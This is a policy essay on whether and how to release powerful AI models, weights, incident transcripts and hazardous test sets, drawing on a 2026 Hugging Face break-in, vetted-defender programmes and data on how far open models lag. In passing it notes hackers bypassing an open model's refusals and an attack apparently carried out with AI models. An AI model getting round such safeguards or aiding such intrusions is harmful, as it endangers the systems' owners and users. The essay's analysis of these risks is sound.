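Defenders can't always rely on closed models. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, these models' filters blocked the work. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the log of more than 17,000 events was full of real attack commands. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, on its own machines. Within hours, it reconstructed the timeline and worked out which credentials the attacker had touched, which would usually have taken days. OpenAI confirmed that this work had begun before the two companies' teams made contact.

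Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials inside Hugging Face. Hugging Face didn't yet know whose models had attacked it. If it had used OpenAI's service, it would have sent the evidence to the company responsible.

In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Hugging Face had its own chips and AI specialists, so its success is weak evidence of how a hospital would manage.

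GLM-5.2 helps attackers as well as defenders. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that a security firm recommended it for advanced defensive work, while hackers on Russian-language forums discussed how easily they could bypass its refusals.

Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an incident, but says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Defenders can follow this advice without anyone publishing the most dangerous model available. GLM-5.2 was good enough for this job even though it was several months behind the best closed models in hacking ability.

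### Dependence on a few companies

Stability AI, which publishes image models, told the NTIA that open models spread economic benefits to small businesses, not just to "Big Tech firms with deep pockets". The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, cited researchers who used the weights of Mistral 7B, a small French model, to cut the computing power needed for fine-tuning by a factor of ten. Savings like that matter most to people who can't afford much hardware.

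Users of closed models also depend on the decisions of the provider and its government. When the US restricted Fable 5 in June, Anthropic switched it off for everyone. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* counts it as a benefit of open weights that a provider can't change or withdraw a model somebody has already downloaded.

Inspection does very little to spread access to powerful AI models or control over them. It can show that a model is dangerous, but it doesn't let a small company use the model or build on it. Joint custody and published access rules would make it harder for one party to abuse its control, though a small group would still have that control.

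Staged release is a better reply because it can end in publication. Anthony Barrett recommended in a comment to the NTIA that developers first offer a secured service and publish the weights only if no substantial harm emerges over a sufficient period. Z.ai used a short version of this for GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it announced on 14 August that it would hold the weights back for two weeks while selected security partners used the model in controlled environments. The *GLM-5.3* page on Hugging Face now has instructions for running the model locally.

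Two weeks is about 10 working days, half the minimum that Charnock and colleagues recommend for even their lowest access level. Before the tests were over, Z.ai had also announced how long the delay would last. A staged release protects people only if a bad test result can postpone or cancel the last stage.

### Marginal risk

Restricting an artefact prevents only the harm that existing public artefacts don't already make possible. Suppose criminals using today's open models carry out 100 serious attacks a year, and would carry out 130 if a developer published a stronger model. Keeping the new model closed would prevent 30 attacks a year, or about 10 in total if another company will publish an equally strong model in four months. The harm that publication would add is called marginal risk, and it is the right thing to measure when deciding whether to publish.

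Estimates of how much harm a new model would add can mislead if developers compare it only with the latest release. If each of 12 successive releases increases harm by 5%, each increase looks minor, but together they increase harm by about 80%. A developer should therefore also compare its model with what was public a year or two ago.

The same reasoning applies to the benefits of release. If open models are similar enough to a closed one for researchers to use them instead, attackers probably can too. A custodian therefore can't easily claim that secrecy greatly hinders attackers without hindering researchers at all. Likewise, anyone who calls a release harmless because similar models are already public has to accept that it will add less to research. The main exception is research on flaws specific to one model, because no other model can substitute for it.

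The size of the marginal risk in biology was largely unknown when the NTIA collected comments in 2024. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security said it knew of no published evaluation of how much biological design tools such as Evo or RFdiffusion would help someone design a weapon.

### How far open models are behind

Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months on its index, which combines many tests. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Estimates for hacking ability are somewhat longer:

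| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Developers can also choose tests that favour their models. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known software flaws, yet Epoch AI places it more than half a year behind on hacking overall. AISI says its results don't predict whether open models will soon match the large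 jump in ability it saw in two closed models in April.

Even four months can be valuable if defenders use the closed model during that time. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, got access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Four months at that pace would equal more than four and a half years at the old one, though the pace would probably fall as the easier bugs ran out.

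A bug fix protects users only once they install it. Anthropic found that its models could turn some published fixes for Firefox and Windows into attacks, so a user who updates late is in more danger than before the fix was published. A browser can update itself within days, but a hospital with old equipment may need longer than the lag to install a fix.

The lag is much less useful for biology. Software can be fixed with an update, but a new vaccine or treatment usually takes far more than four months to develop and distribute. A biological model should therefore stay restricted for longer than a hacking model, even if the lag is the same.

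MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, rejects the view that the short lag makes restriction pointless because someone else will soon publish an equivalent. He opposes a general ban on open models but wants them to face the same government review as closed ones, with a ban on those that fail. He argues that bad actors would need a platform such as Hugging Face or a cloud company to get or run the weights, and that US law can reach both. This argument is too optimistic about downloads, since people can share files over BitTorrent, but it is more plausible for large-scale use, which takes a lot of chips. MacCarthy accepts that US law can't easily reach facilities abroad and that the policy would need cooperation with China.

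### Access for vetted defenders

Developers can keep a dangerous model's weights and let approved people use the model over an interface, with fewer refusals than ordinary customers get. This gives them an option between publishing the model and showing it only to inspectors.

Anthropic began doing this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave roughly 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview. *Expanding Project Glasswing* reports that these organisations found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that Anthropic was adding about 150 more organisations, each of which first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. By late November, vetted defenders and life scientists could apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, the less restricted counterpart of Fable 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse.

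OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two tiers: Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general models with looser safeguards, and Daybreak Red adds models trained for security research. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) measured how often models responded to advanced requests, such as how to get past a login. GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5% with its usual safeguards and 2.0% under Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available under Red, responded to 95.0%. These are OpenAI's own figures, and they measure how often the models responded rather than the quality of the answers.

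Blue therefore helps mainly with routine defensive work that the separate filters would block. OpenAI now accepts individuals only for Blue and reserves Red, the tier that makes the biggest difference, for approved businesses, so independent researchers usually can't get it. For the newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, Blue alone doesn't reduce refusals.

The controls on defenders' access resemble those on an inspector's account. OpenAI verifies users' identities, monitors what they do and has required hardware security keys for individual accounts since September. Users may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and may not resell their access. But a defender takes the answers away, including working attack code, so the strict limits on what leaves an inspection facility can't apply. The theft of a defender's account would be serious, because the thief could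 misuse the model until OpenAI noticed and cut off access, but the thief would not get the weights.

These programmes are probably the best available use of the months before open models catch up, but they don't fully replace open weights. Users can't examine the model's internals, and the company decides who gets access. OpenAI introduced Blue only in August, after the attack on Hugging Face. If Blue had existed in July, it might have let Hugging Face analyse the attack with a closed model, but Hugging Face would still have had to send the attacker's data outside its own machines. A government can also interrupt the service. A defender who relies on such a programme should keep a somewhat weaker open model as a backup.

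### Four artefacts, four answers

The right arrangement depends on the artefact. The sizes below assume a biological model with 1 billion parameters, 1,300 transcripts of 1 million tokens each, and a test set of 1,000 one-page questions and answers.

| | Frontier weights with severe hacking ability | Small biological design model | Incident transcripts | Hazardous test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
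| Size | 2 TB, or 0.5 TB compressed | 2 GB | About 5 GB | About 3 MB |
| Harm if leaked | Very high at first, falling as people fix flaws | Uncertain, possibly severe and lasting | High until people fix the flaws and change the passwords | Weapon knowledge, and a test that no longer works |
| Public equivalents | Open models some months behind | Several public design tools | None for that incident | Scattered facts, but not the selection |
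| Who needs it | Evaluators and software defenders | Many biologists and drug designers | Investigators, victims, other developers | A few evaluators and subject experts |
| Best fit | Inspection, plus use by vetted defenders | Release if it adds little risk, otherwise hosted use | Inspection first, then release with redactions | Inspection, with very limited sharing |

Nobody in the table needs a copy of the frontier weights. Evaluators can work in a guarded facility, and defenders can use the model over an interface. Every few months, the developer could compare the model with the best open models. Once the open models can do much the same damage, keeping the weights secret prevents little harm. The developer could then consider publishing them, after checking that the model isn't dangerous in some other way.

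The biological model is much harder to guard. It would fit on a memory stick and run on a home computer, so sharing copies with selected laboratories would be a poor compromise. If tests show that it adds little to what public tools can do, the developer should release it, because many biologists will want to adapt it to their own work. If it adds a lot, the developer could let vetted scientists use it through an interface and screen the designs they request.

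A third possibility is to train a version without the most dangerous data and release that. Casper and colleagues cite work, some of it by O'Brien, in which filtering the training data significantly reduced language models' knowledge of topics related to biological weapons. In one case the filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as the training, but it also removed many harmless documents. Another group's attempt with gpt-oss didn't work. These were language models, so a developer would have to test whether filtering also limits a model that designs proteins or viruses, and whether someone could restore the missing ability by fine-tuning it.

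Incident transcripts have no substitute. Researchers can use an open model to study how similar systems behave, but not to find out what happened on Hugging Face's servers. The victim should get the relevant parts immediately, while outside investigators read the whole set under controlled conditions. Once engineers have fixed the vulnerabilities, most of the danger is gone, and the custodian should publish far more than the thirty excerpts that OpenAI allowed. A company may still want to hide its models' raw reasoning from competitors, but an independent reviewer should weigh that commercial reason separately from any safety reason.

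The test set is the smallest of the four and the only one that would lose much of its value if published. Limits on outgoing data hardly protect it, because it is only 3 MB. The owner should keep the questions and have the model brought to them, for example in a sealed enclave, as evaluators did with their secret questions for Gemini. A few experts still have to read the questions and answers, since an error in the answer key would make every score misleading. The owner can publish the method, the scores and some harmless sample questions, so that outsiders can judge whether the test is any good.
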